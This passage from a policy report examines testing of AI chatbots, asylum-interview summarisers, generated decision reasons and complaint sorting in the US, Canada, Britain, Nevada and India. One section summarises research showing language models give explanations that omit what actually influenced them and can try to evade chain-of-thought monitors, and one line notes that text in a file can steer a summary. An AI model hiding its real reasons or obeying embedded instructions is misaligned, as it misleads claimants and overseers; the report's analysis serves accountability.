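The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 rated the answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the city put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating, and people who are wrongly told "no" and believe it have no reason to complain. A new mayor, looking for savings, had the chatbot taken down by 4 February 2026.

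Canada's tax agency, which also pays benefits, shows why the same tests should cover staff. Auditors telephoned its call centres with general questions. Agents accurately answered 17% of those about individual taxes and just over 54% of those about business taxes or benefits (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres*). Escoto (2025) reports that the agency's chatbot, Charlie, was right about a third of the time. Charlie was then a rule-based program, not a language model.

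The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. With so few questions, one more correct answer would have raised Charlie's score from 33% to 50%. In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie with a generative version that scored about 90% in the agency's tests before release. That is far better than the 17% in the auditors' calls, but the tests and the calls used different questions.

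Britain's GOV.UK Chat had much more testing before release. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it was good enough to publish on gov.uk. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the team scores completeness and consistency separately from factual accuracy, and has people review problems that automated monitoring flags in live conversations.

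The service opened quietly in the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it had handled more than 15,000 questions by then, and that benefits were among the most popular subjects. If 10% of the answers fell short, that would be about 1,500 answers. Nobody has published how many of those would have put someone off claiming.

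Tests by outsiders suggest where errors remain. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes tests by LITRG, a group that works on tax for people with low incomes. When the testers asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment, the answer began with a confident "No". This is right only if the person's total income, not just the pension, is £35,000 or less. The chatbot suggested checking the threshold further down, where a hurried reader might miss it. It also wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax.

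The Times asked the chatbot about tax-free childcare for a parent whose income was rising from £99,000 to £100,000. According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, the chatbot reportedly replied that no upper limit affected the parent at that level. Support stops when adjusted income goes over £100,000, so this parent might well keep it, but a parent who read that answer and then accepted a bonus could lose it.

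The UK government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among the questions the chatbot is designed to handle. The Government Digital Service maintains that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice", but a pensioner who gets a discouraging reply will treat it as advice. Amnesty International UK told Big Issue that it would be concerned if the chatbot gave any information that could dissuade people from requesting social security.

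### Who bears the loss

In the United States, a person who relies on wrong official advice usually bears the loss. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an outdated rule, so he worked extra hours as a school bus driver and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that he could not recover the money, because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay only what Congress has authorised. If wrong advice were binding, an employee, or now a chatbot, could commit public money by mistake. The Court also feared that agencies would give out less information if they had to pay for errors. The ruling covers federal money, and state courts apply their own rules to state benefits.

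British law makes it slightly easier to hold the state to its advice, through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. A public body may have to honour a clear assurance if going back on it would be unfair enough to be an abuse of power. Which?, a consumer organisation, explains that the tax authority considers whether its advice was clear and unconditional, and whether the person acted on it and would end up worse off. Which? thinks users of GOV.UK Chat are unlikely to succeed with such a claim because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance. These warnings protect the government in court, even though some people do not follow them.

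A private company had less success with a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who kept a screenshot, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out refunds after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages. No statute limited what the airline could pay, so the case is a poor guide to what a benefits claimant could recover.

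Unlike Richmond, who wanted money that the statute denied him, Dana would have qualified if she had applied on time, so backdating her claim would solve the problem. British regulations of 1987 allow up to three months' backdating for some older benefits if an officer's information led the claimant to believe a claim would fail, but they do not mention chatbots. Universal Credit has replaced most of those benefits, and its list of accepted reasons for backdating does not include wrong advice. Britain would therefore have to change its regulations to adopt the rule suggested earlier for Dana's state, that bad advice from the official chatbot always counts as good cause.

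### Testing the answers

The best test questions are ones where "no" is a tempting but wrong answer. An agency can find them in denials that claimants overturned on appeal, helpline records, the case files of advice charities and published errors such as the one about Guardian's Allowance. Each question needs a note of what the answer must say and must never say. For Dana's question, the answer must explain that some reasons for quitting count and that she can apply, and it must never state that people who quit cannot claim.

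The testers should then ask each question in several ways. One version might be "I quit my job, can I get unemployment?" and another "walked out bc they left me alone on nights, do i get anything". Native speakers should write the versions in other languages, and the testers should ask the chatbot every version several times. Suppose they have ten versions, one of them in Spanish, and ask each five times. If the chatbot gets 48 of the 50 answers right, it scores 96%. But if both mistakes were in Spanish, it got only three of the five Spanish answers right. The agency should publish the result for each language as well as the average.

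GOV.UK Chat avoids this problem by not offering translation, because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers will be accurate. This is cautious, but it leaves out many of the people who most need help with the system.

Mistakes also need weights, because wrongly telling a claimant "no" does more damage than giving the wrong office address. The example below uses invented weights and results for two chatbots that each answered 100 questions.

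| Result | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 0 | 95 | 88 |
| Wrongly discourages a claim | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaves out a condition or deadline that matters | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Declines to answer, but gives a working contact | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Weighted total (lower is better) | | 85 | 28 |

Chatbot A is more accurate, but chatbot B is safer for claimants. People will disagree about whether a wrong "no" deserves a weight of 20 or 10, but B would score better with either. The agency should set the weights before it sees the results. Wrongly telling someone that she need not report income should also carry a high weight, since she may have to repay benefits or face an accusation of fraud.

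The agency should repeat the tests at regular intervals and whenever the model, its instructions or the official pages change. The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) reports that America.gov, a federal chatbot that opened on 29 September 2026, answers questions about benefits and eligibility. Within days it had stopped answering some political questions that it had answered at launch, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Its answers about benefits could change just as quickly, and with less publicity.

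Test questions cover only the errors that somebody thought of, so the agency should also have experienced staff read a regular sample of real conversations in which the chatbot suggested that a person might not qualify. The agency has no list of the claims that people never made, and these conversations are the closest it can get to one.

### Letting the claimant check and go further

The chatbot should follow each statement about eligibility with the exact words of the official passage it relied on. If it gives only a link, the reader has to open a long page and find the right paragraph. Ordinary software should copy the passage from the page, since a language model might alter it. The first sentence of a reply should include any condition that could change the answer, so the winter fuel reply should have begun "Only if your total income is more than £35,000".

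Quoting a source does not help a claimant whose case falls under an exception set out in another document. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* notes that GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance rather than the tax authority's manuals. When detailed rules are outside the chatbot's sources, it should tell people that exceptions may exist and where to ask about them.

Claimants also need a record of what the chatbot told them. GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversations for 90 days and its own logs for 12 months, and it stores them separately from people's login identities. Workers at a London charity told Big Issue that some people fear their data could affect their benefits. Separate storage protects privacy, but it makes it hard to prove later who received which answer. LITRG advises people to take screenshots. It would be better to let users download a transcript with the date and a reference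 number that matches the agency's log. They could then decide whether to connect it to a claim. If the agency discovers a wrong answer, it can search the logs and put a correction in the saved conversations of everyone who received it.

Some questions need a human adviser. In the pilots, some GOV.UK Chat users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, which the service did not offer. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to an adviser. The adviser should receive the transcript so that the claimant does not have to start again. The agency should also test its advisers with the same questions as the chatbot, because sending claimants from a chatbot that is 90% accurate to a call centre that is 17% accurate would not protect them from wrong advice.

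Above all, the chatbot must never stop a claimant from applying. It may tell her that a rule seems to count against her, but it should also give her the means to apply and explain that only an official can decide. Under federal food assistance rules, a household can apply with only a name, an address and a signature, and any benefits normally run from the day it files.

One objection to letting everyone apply is that hopeless applications waste the time of claimants and officials. About 46% of the 140,760 childcare applications made through New York's MyCity portal turned out to be ineligible. The Comptroller wanted the portal to check income and the child's age, and to warn people who might not qualify. The city replied that state law leaves eligibility to social services agencies, and that the limits have exceptions, for instance for homeless families and children with special needs. A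 warning that lists the exceptions and still lets people apply would address both concerns. Some applicants will still be refused, but they will have a decision they can challenge.

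## Checking case summaries and written reasons

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, now gives the officials who decide claims a summary written by a language model. A model can also draft the reasons for a decision. A bad summary can mislead the official, and a claimant given bad reasons may misjudge whether to appeal.

### The Home Office pilots

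The Home Office's short *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is the main source of information on the accuracy of the department's two asylum tools. The department tried the summarisation tool in two offices that happened to be available, in two eight-week rounds between May and October 2024. In the first round, 60 adjudicators used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The adjudicators logged their own work, covering 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

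Adjudicators with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies roughly 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Less typing at the decision stage probably doesn't explain this, because the time was saved on reviewing transcripts. Adjudicators may instead have reread less. The tool was partly meant to help them return to a case they had already seen, and users described the summary as a refresher. An adjudicator who read the transcript once and later used the summary instead of rereading it would save time and still know the evidence. The published figures don't distinguish this from only skimming the transcript.

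Technical specialists, the staff who check adjudicators' work, read every summary before anyone used it. They rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The department then checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion in each were sound. It concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

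But the adjudicators in that comparison never saw the rejected summaries. Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries and 90 are defective. Under the pilot's rules, adjudicators would get only the other 910. In ordinary use nobody screens the summaries first, so all 90 defective ones would reach an adjudicator. The pilot therefore gives no evidence on whether adjudicators notice a defective summary, which is what matters most to the people whose interviews it misreports.

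The evidence on quality is thin even for screened summaries. The evaluation does not give the sample size, and the scores came from Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covers the second half of 2025, casts doubt on those records. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the department's figure was 62%, and they could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers check the technical specialists' work. In the year from April 2024, which includes the pilots, only 28% of these second-level checks on decisions had a satisfactory result. Technical specialists also did the screening that produced the 9%, so that figure may not be reliable either.

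Routine checks in the same year found 7% of decisions probably wrong. If the department sampled 50 decisions from each group, it would expect three or four wrong ones in each. If the tool had raised the error rate to 10%, the department would expect about five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The other widely quoted figure is that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It comes from a survey that 26 of the 60 first-round users answered, so it represents about six people. About 20 of the 26 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only about 11 thought it contained the right amount of information. The second-round survey got six replies, which the department left out. The designers did not link statements in the summary to passages in the transcript because they wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said this cancelled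 much of the potential time saving, presumably because they had to search for each passage.

The companion tool, which searches the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries, had its own pilot in late 2024. Fifty adjudicators logged 270 cases with it, and 30 logged 214 without. It saved 37 minutes a case, and users said that 82% of their queries got enough information and references. The government estimates that the two tools together save about an hour a case, but this figure adds up results from different offices and different people. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the country notes are already summaries, and slow to be updated, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". A fact can be left out at either stage. However, the tool gives references, and adjudicators are supposed to open the full note.

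The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before any full rollout, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages and evaluating them again in live use.

### Live use

All the asylum offices had the search tool by July 2025. The summarisation tool followed on 27 April 2026. Norris, the responsible minister, told Parliament in one written answer dated 28 April that the tool had become operational, and in another of the same date that it had not. Officials presumably drafted the second answer earlier. When an MP asked that month about error rates, Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%.

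The first figures from live use were published in October 2026 in Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The department's specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from an immigration law information service, reports that 22% failed the first check and that 30 of the 56 summaries sent for a second check failed that too. If only those 30 count as failures, the rate is 15%.

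Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the department had changed the test. In the pilot, specialists rejected a summary if information was missing. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's description of the newer marking form, which has five criteria. A summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. A third criterion covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a summary cannot fail because of a bad score on this criterion. A summary could therefore omit an account of torture and still pass if the specialist found it useful and consistent. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer test looks more lenient on omissions, the error that should worry the department most.

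Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the calculation uses Illingworth's estimate of 70,000 cases, based on a monthly average of 17,515. That estimate seems too high, because fewer than 50,000 cases were awaiting a first decision in November 2025. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries in the same period, the specialists checked 1% of them, which is still very little for a new tool.

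Other checks are weaker still. The regular quality review checks whether the adjudicator considered every document, but does not cover the summary itself. Adjudicators can report bad summaries by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were defective, there would have been 3,000 to report. Adjudicators either miss the defects or do not report them. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped. The department plans no independent audit, saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", although that seems a better reason to hold an audit than to go without one.

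Applicants do not learn that a model summarised their interview. Norris told Parliament in April that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed this by letter in August. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the department's general defence that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. A spokesperson added that the department monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

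*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), states that caseworkers do not have to verify the model's output against the original. Norris's assurance that adjudicators must read all the evidence does not contradict this, because an adjudicator can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. If she writes the decision two weeks later with only the summary open, she may rely on its version of events.

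Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had grown by 29%. These figures are weak evidence against the tools, because the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June. The department therefore had fewer cases to decide, and the remaining ones may have been harder.

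Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools, and its barristers think parts of the scheme are unlawful. The borders inspector has asked the group for information while choosing next year's topics. The department may also have to change the model. WIRED says the tools run on GPT-4, which OpenAI will retire in January, according to Bot Mutiny. Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, a 2024 version. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the pilot's 9% and the live 22% would not apply to it, so the department would have to start measuring again.

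### Why omissions are harder to notice than inventions

Karim, an invented applicant, gives these answers in his asylum interview:

1. I had a print shop, and from 2019 I printed leaflets for the opposition.
2. In March 2023 the police took my machines and held me for two days.
3. They burned my arm. Then my uncle paid them and they let me go.
4. I went to my sister in the capital. For three months nobody came.
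5. Then an officer from the same station asked her neighbour where I was. I left that week.

A model summarises them as follows:

> The applicant ran a print shop and printed leaflets for the opposition. In March 2023 police seized his machines and detained him for two days. After his release he lived with his sister in the capital for three months without incident, and then left the country.

Every statement in the summary is true, but the summary leaves out the burn, which is evidence of torture, and the officer's visit to the neighbour. The second omission may do more damage because it makes the capital look safe, and the Home Office can refuse asylum to somebody who could live safely in another part of his own country. An adjudicator who read only the summary might refuse the claim in a careful and well-reasoned decision.

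Now suppose the model had invented a party membership card. An adjudicator who wanted to rely on the card would look for it in the transcript and not find it. She can check the whole summary for inventions by looking for each of its half-dozen statements in the transcript. To check it for omissions, she has to read all the answers and decide which ones matter, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. This is easy with five answers, but a real transcript may have several hundred.

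Inventions also tend to come to light later, because somebody on the other side checks. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) describes a Home Office refusal that relied on an official note stating that a Moroccan woman and her child could safely return home. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. According to WIRED, the judge called it "AI hallucinated", though it is unclear whether either asylum tool was involved. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports a similar failure in Canada, in a decision against a man who had lived there since 2016. Whatever produced these references, a lawyer could look them up and find that they didn't exist, but there is no reference to look up when a summary leaves out the sentence about Karim's arm.

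An adjudicator who conducted the interview may remember it. In the inspectors' survey of 252 adjudicators, 73% said they always or often decided the claims of people they had interviewed. But memory fades, and over the year to May 2025 the department lost 42% of its adjudicators, typically after about 11 months in the job. Many files must therefore pass to someone who never met the applicant.

Officials' own notes also leave things out, and the Home Office has not published a comparison of their omissions with the model's. It could run one cheaply by asking adjudicators to summarise a few dozen old transcripts, then having specialists mark those summaries and the model's without knowing which were which.

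### Summaries that shortchange some people

Omissions do the most harm when they repeatedly affect the same group. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with the care records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a copy of each record with the person's gender swapped, had several models summarise both versions, and compared nearly 30,000 pairs of summaries. Since the two versions differed only in gender, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

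Google's Gemma model mentioned physical and mental health more often in summaries about men than in those about women, and it used words such as "disabled" and "unable" more. One summary described a man of 84 as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. When the same person was presented as a woman, the summary described her as independent and able to manage her own personal care despite her limitations. A council that used these summaries to allocate help could easily give the woman less. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap, so an agency can reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully.

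Either summary might pass a check against the file, because each could be accurate in what it includes. The bias appears only when somebody compares the two. An agency can repeat the test on its own old files, changing gender, nationality or religion where the case stays coherent. Asylum cases often don't, because a woman's account of persecution may make no sense as a man's. The Home Office pilot did not include a paired test. Its evaluation compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but reported too few cases to test fully for other groups.

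Errors can also arise before a case is summarised. Many British councils give social workers tools that record and transcribe conversations and turn them into case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed social workers from 17 councils for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). The social workers valued the time saved, and some said they could pay more attention to their clients. But one described a note that reported suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. Interviews cannot establish how common such errors are, but they suggest that checking a summary against its transcript is not enough when software also wrote the transcript, and that the agency should keep the recording until the time for a challenge has passed. In April 2026 Norris stated that the Home Office did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews.

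Text in a file can itself steer a summary, because a model may treat a sentence in somebody's letter as an instruction to follow.

### Can a model give the real reasons?

Suppose an adjudicator finds no evidence that Dana Whitlock warned her manager about the staffing, and denies her unemployment claim for that reason. If the notice gives that reason, Dana can send in the email that contains her warning. But if a model drafts the notice from only the case file and the outcome, it may write that she "did not take reasonable steps to preserve her employment". That is an acceptable legal reason, but Dana can't tell from it that the agency overlooked her email.

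Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, argue that agencies should not use generated text to justify decisions in this way. They imagine a disability agency that scores claims by the words in them. A claimant needs 100 points. She loses 50 for being able to walk, but only 25 if her record shows that she uses a walker and manages only 300 feet. Anyone can follow those rules, but a system trained on a huge number of past cases might deduct 20 points for some people and 30 for others, with so many layers of exceptions that nobody could explain the calculation. The agency would then be tempted to have a chatbot, trained on old decisions, write an opinion defending the score.

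The chatbot did not calculate the score, so its opinion would be what Pasquale and Malgieri call a "post hoc" construct, made to fit the result, even if it were fluent and cited the right precedents. A claimant could spend her appeal refuting reasons that had nothing to do with her denial. The argument is correct for a system built like this, and improving the chatbot would not change that unless the chatbot could determine what produced the score.

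Their broader claim, that language models cannot apply law to facts because they only predict the next word, is less convincing. Knowing how a program produces text does not settle what it can do, and models are far more capable than they were in 2024. Researchers can test whether a model's explanation of its answer matches what produced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons why A was correct. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

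Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but somebody reading it may not learn what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

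Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks hard enough to need intermediate steps. If that carries over to claims, a model's written reasoning is decent evidence of how it counted the weeks in a late application, but poor evidence of why it found a claimant unconvincing, because a model can form that kind of impression without writing anything down.

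Companies have since replaced the models in all of these experiments, and the percentages will have changed. An agency can run the same experiment on the system it means to buy. The agency takes old files, adds a line that should make no difference, such as a note that a supervisor expects a refusal, and counts how often the added line changes the recommendation without appearing in the stated reasons.

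Officials, like language models, can give reasons that were not the true causes of their decisions. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and none mentioned position. Similarly, an adjudicator who distrusts a man because of his accent may sincerely write that his dates were inconsistent. If reasons had to report the true causes of a decision, many human decisions would not meet that requirement.

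The reply is good, and it means agencies should not demand from a model a kind of self-knowledge that people lack. But it does not address another part of Pasquale and Malgieri's argument, about how writing helps the person who decides. A judge who has to write an opinion goes back to the statute and sometimes finds that it does not support her first impression. A tool that writes a polished defence of whatever she already thinks lets her skip that step. This seems the best argument against generated reasons, and it applies even if the model's text is accurate.

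Staff who have never learned to write a refusal, and whose managers count their decisions, will be tempted to use a chatbot. *An inspection of asylum casework* found that 60% of the adjudicators it surveyed disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusals. It also found evidence that Home Office staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, although the department does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these instances.

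Pasquale and Malgieri would still let an agency use automated scoring to approve the most obviously deserving claims without written reasons, but they would never let the system refuse a plausible claim. An applicant who gets her money quickly has little use for an explanation. Pasquale and Malgieri cite one year of American disability applications, about 1.04 million, of which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end. More than 200,000 people therefore waited, some for years, for money the state eventually agreed it owed them.

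### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada's planned tool for unemployment appeals would use one model to both summarize the evidence and draft the ruling. *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (Feathers, 2024) reported that the state had hired Google to build it for about $1.4 million. Ho and colleagues still described the tool as a plan in late 2025, so the promised time of five minutes per case was only a forecast.

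The design combines the two problems. If the model overlooks a piece of testimony, it will recommend an outcome that makes sense without it and write reasons that do not mention it. A human referee who checked the draft for contradictions would find none. However, she may have heard the witnesses herself, which gives her an advantage over someone who inherits an asylum file.

A mistake of this kind would also be hard to undo. The losing party can appeal to a state board of review and then to court, but under Nevada law the court may rule only on questions of law and must accept the board's findings of fact if evidence supports them. A finding that Dana never warned her manager could therefore stand because the care home's testimony supports it, even if Dana's testimony was left out of the draft. If Nevada goes ahead, the referee should write down her own findings before she sees the draft.

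### Links, notes and the claimant's own check

Each statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from. Links make fabricated statements easy to catch, because a reader can see when a source is missing and can check in seconds whether the linked passage supports the statement. They also remove the need to search through transcripts, which was a complaint in the Home Office pilot.

They do much less about omissions, unless the software also shows the adjudicator which parts of the transcript the summary did not use. The software should mark these parts sentence by sentence, because marking whole answers would not be enough in Karim's case. He mentions the burn in the same answer as his release and the officer's visit in the same answer as his departure, and the summary includes both the release and the departure. In a long interview most sentences will be unused, many of them for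 good reason, so the agency could add a fixed list of subjects that the summary must cover, such as injuries, threats, detention and attempts to live elsewhere. Where the model finds nothing on a subject, the summary should say so, for example with "No injuries mentioned", because an adjudicator can easily overlook a subject that is missing. The adjudicator would then check that statement against the transcript.

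The adjudicator should record her grounds before any model drafts the written reasons. A short note is enough, and in Dana's case it might read: "Quit over staffing. No evidence she told the manager. Employer says she gave no reason. Denied for lack of warning." The system stores the note with a timestamp, and the model turns it into a letter using only those grounds. The adjudicator then checks that the letter contains all of them and adds none. Dana learns the actual reason, and a judge on appeal can compare the letter with the note.

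Writing the note takes up some of the time the model saves, and an adjudicator can rationalise in a note as easily as in a letter. But the grounds are then her own, and putting them into words may make her realise that she never looked for the email. If the system also recommends an outcome, it should withhold the recommendation until she has saved the note, because she might otherwise copy it.

The claimant should check the summary too. Karim would see at once that his arm was missing from it. The Home Office already lets applicants correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, so it could send the summary with the transcript and ask whether anything important is missing. The agency should do this before the decision, and the adjudicator should work from the version the claimant saw, because a new summary may leave out something else.

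This safeguard has limits. Many asylum applicants do not read English and many have no lawyer, so they would need the summary in their own language, and translation can introduce errors. Some will not reply, and the department must not treat silence as agreement that the summary is complete, which was roughly the mistake made in Robodebt. Staff also need time to read the replies. But the summary contains only the applicant's own account, so the department can hardly claim a need to keep it secret from the applicant, and a one-page summary is much easier to check than a 50-page transcript.

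## Checking how complaints are sorted and closed

A claimant whose payment stops without a formal decision can only complain. Agencies now use AI to route complaints, and some are considering it for replies. The software may send her complaint to an office with no power over her payment, or help an official close it while the money is still missing. In either case, the agency may count the complaint as handled on time in its statistics.

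India's central complaints portal is a good place to study how complaints are sorted and closed, because the department that runs it publishes detailed monthly figures and has recently added a chatbot at the start of the process.

### From the first message to the closed file

The Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System, or CPGRAMS, takes complaints about central ministries and state governments. Ordinarily, a person must identify the responsible ministry and pick a category and sub-category. The portal passes the complaint to a grievance officer, who looks into it or forwards it, writes a short report on the action taken and closes it. Ministries have had 21 days to do this since August 2024, down from 30. Afterwards the person can give feedback or file an appeal, which here means asking for a second look at a closed complaint rather than challenging a determination.

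Prokerala's *Govt's CPGRAMS becomes one of world's largest digital public grievance redressal platforms* (2026) reports, from an official factsheet, that yearly complaints to the portal rose from about 300,000 in 2014 to 2.7 million in 2024, and that central ministries cut the average time to close a complaint from 157 days to 15 in 2025. *CPGRAMS Crosses 15.2 Lakh Grievances* (2026) gives an average of 13 days for the first half of 2026.

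On 30 May 2026 the government launched Samadhan Didi, a chatbot that takes complaints by voice or text in any of 22 languages, using speech and translation software from Bhashini, a government language service. The chatbot asks follow-up questions and then chooses the ministry and category itself. The May CPGRAMS report on the states (2026) refers to "advanced AI capabilities" without naming a model. Outlook Money's *CPGRAMS Grievance Redressal* adds that the complaint reaches the responsible officer without manual intervention. This helps because few people know which of some 90 ministries and departments is holding up their money.

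At a press conference on 17 June, the responsible minister, Jitendra Singh, called the government's approach "AI plus HI" (human intelligence) and said that "AI alone may not be giving the optimal results". Tribune's *Govt develops AI-HI hybrid grievance redressal model to boost citizen satisfaction* (2026) reports that he also admitted that the government had first concentrated on disposing of complaints, at a rate Tech Observer puts above 95%, but that people often remained dissatisfied.

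Under this model, software chooses which officer handles each complaint. An officer who receives one by mistake can see that it isn't hers, but she may not know whose it is, and closing it is quicker than finding out.

### Closed and resolved

Central ministries received 220,909 complaints in July 2026 and "redressed" 216,827, according to that month's report from CPGRAMS (2026). "Redressed" means that an officer closed the complaint. The main evidence on whether the problem was solved is feedback from the people who complained. At the Ministry of Labour and Employment, which gets the most complaints, only 1,178 of 6,589 feedback responses (18%) counted as satisfied.

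That figure is probably too low for complainants as a whole. The department was moving to a new multilingual call centre and used only online feedback that month. As with the ratings of New York's chatbot, respondents chose whether to take part and were probably angrier than most. Calls reach people who would never have visited the website. The June report from CPGRAMS (2026) records 42,226 call-centre responses about central ministries, while the July scores included none. In the April report from CPGRAMS (2026), 58% of 9,009 calls about the Labour Ministry counted as showing satisfaction, though the formula then included 633 partial solutions and 30 late ones.

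Most people gave no feedback. The ministry closed 27,973 complaints in July, not counting duplicates. If each online response concerned a different one of these, about 21,400 people gave none. The share of people who were satisfied could then be anywhere from 4%, if everyone who didn't respond was dissatisfied, to 81%, if they were all satisfied.

Official satisfaction rates can also be misleadingly high. The May report gives a 65% satisfaction rate for the states, but this covers only people whose complaints the call centre had marked as resolved, who made up 43% of the 32,283 respondents. Of all respondents, 28% were satisfied.

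None of these figures measures the effect of Samadhan Didi, because they mix complaints from every channel and because three ministries and departments also got new complaint categories in July. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the department would have to publish transfers, appeals and feedback separately for complaints the chatbot sorted and for similar complaints that people categorised on their own.

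### What the official index rewards

Each month the department ranks ministries on an index that works like a score out of 100. The largest item, worth 20.25 points, is the share of complaints closed within 21 days with a report of the action taken. Positive feedback and a low rate of appeals are worth up to 15 points each. Appeals lower a ministry's score whether or not they are justified. Ministries also earn points for short average handling times and small backlogs.

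Suppose two ministries each receive 1,000 complaints, half of which take five weeks to fix. Ministry A keeps the slow ones open until it has fixed them. Ministry B closes them on day 21 with a note that the matter is under process. At A, 80% of feedback is positive and 5% of people appeal, compared with 40% and 20% at B.

| Item | Maximum | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed on time with a report | 20.25 | 10.1 | 20.3 |
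| Positive feedback | 15 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Few appeals | 15 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| Total | 50.25 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

Ministry B ranks higher, and the items for average time and backlog would widen its lead. These numbers are invented, but the real ranking includes a similar case. The Department of Telecommunications came second of 44 large ministries and departments in July, although only 12% of its online feedback was positive and appeals equalled 22% of the complaints it closed.

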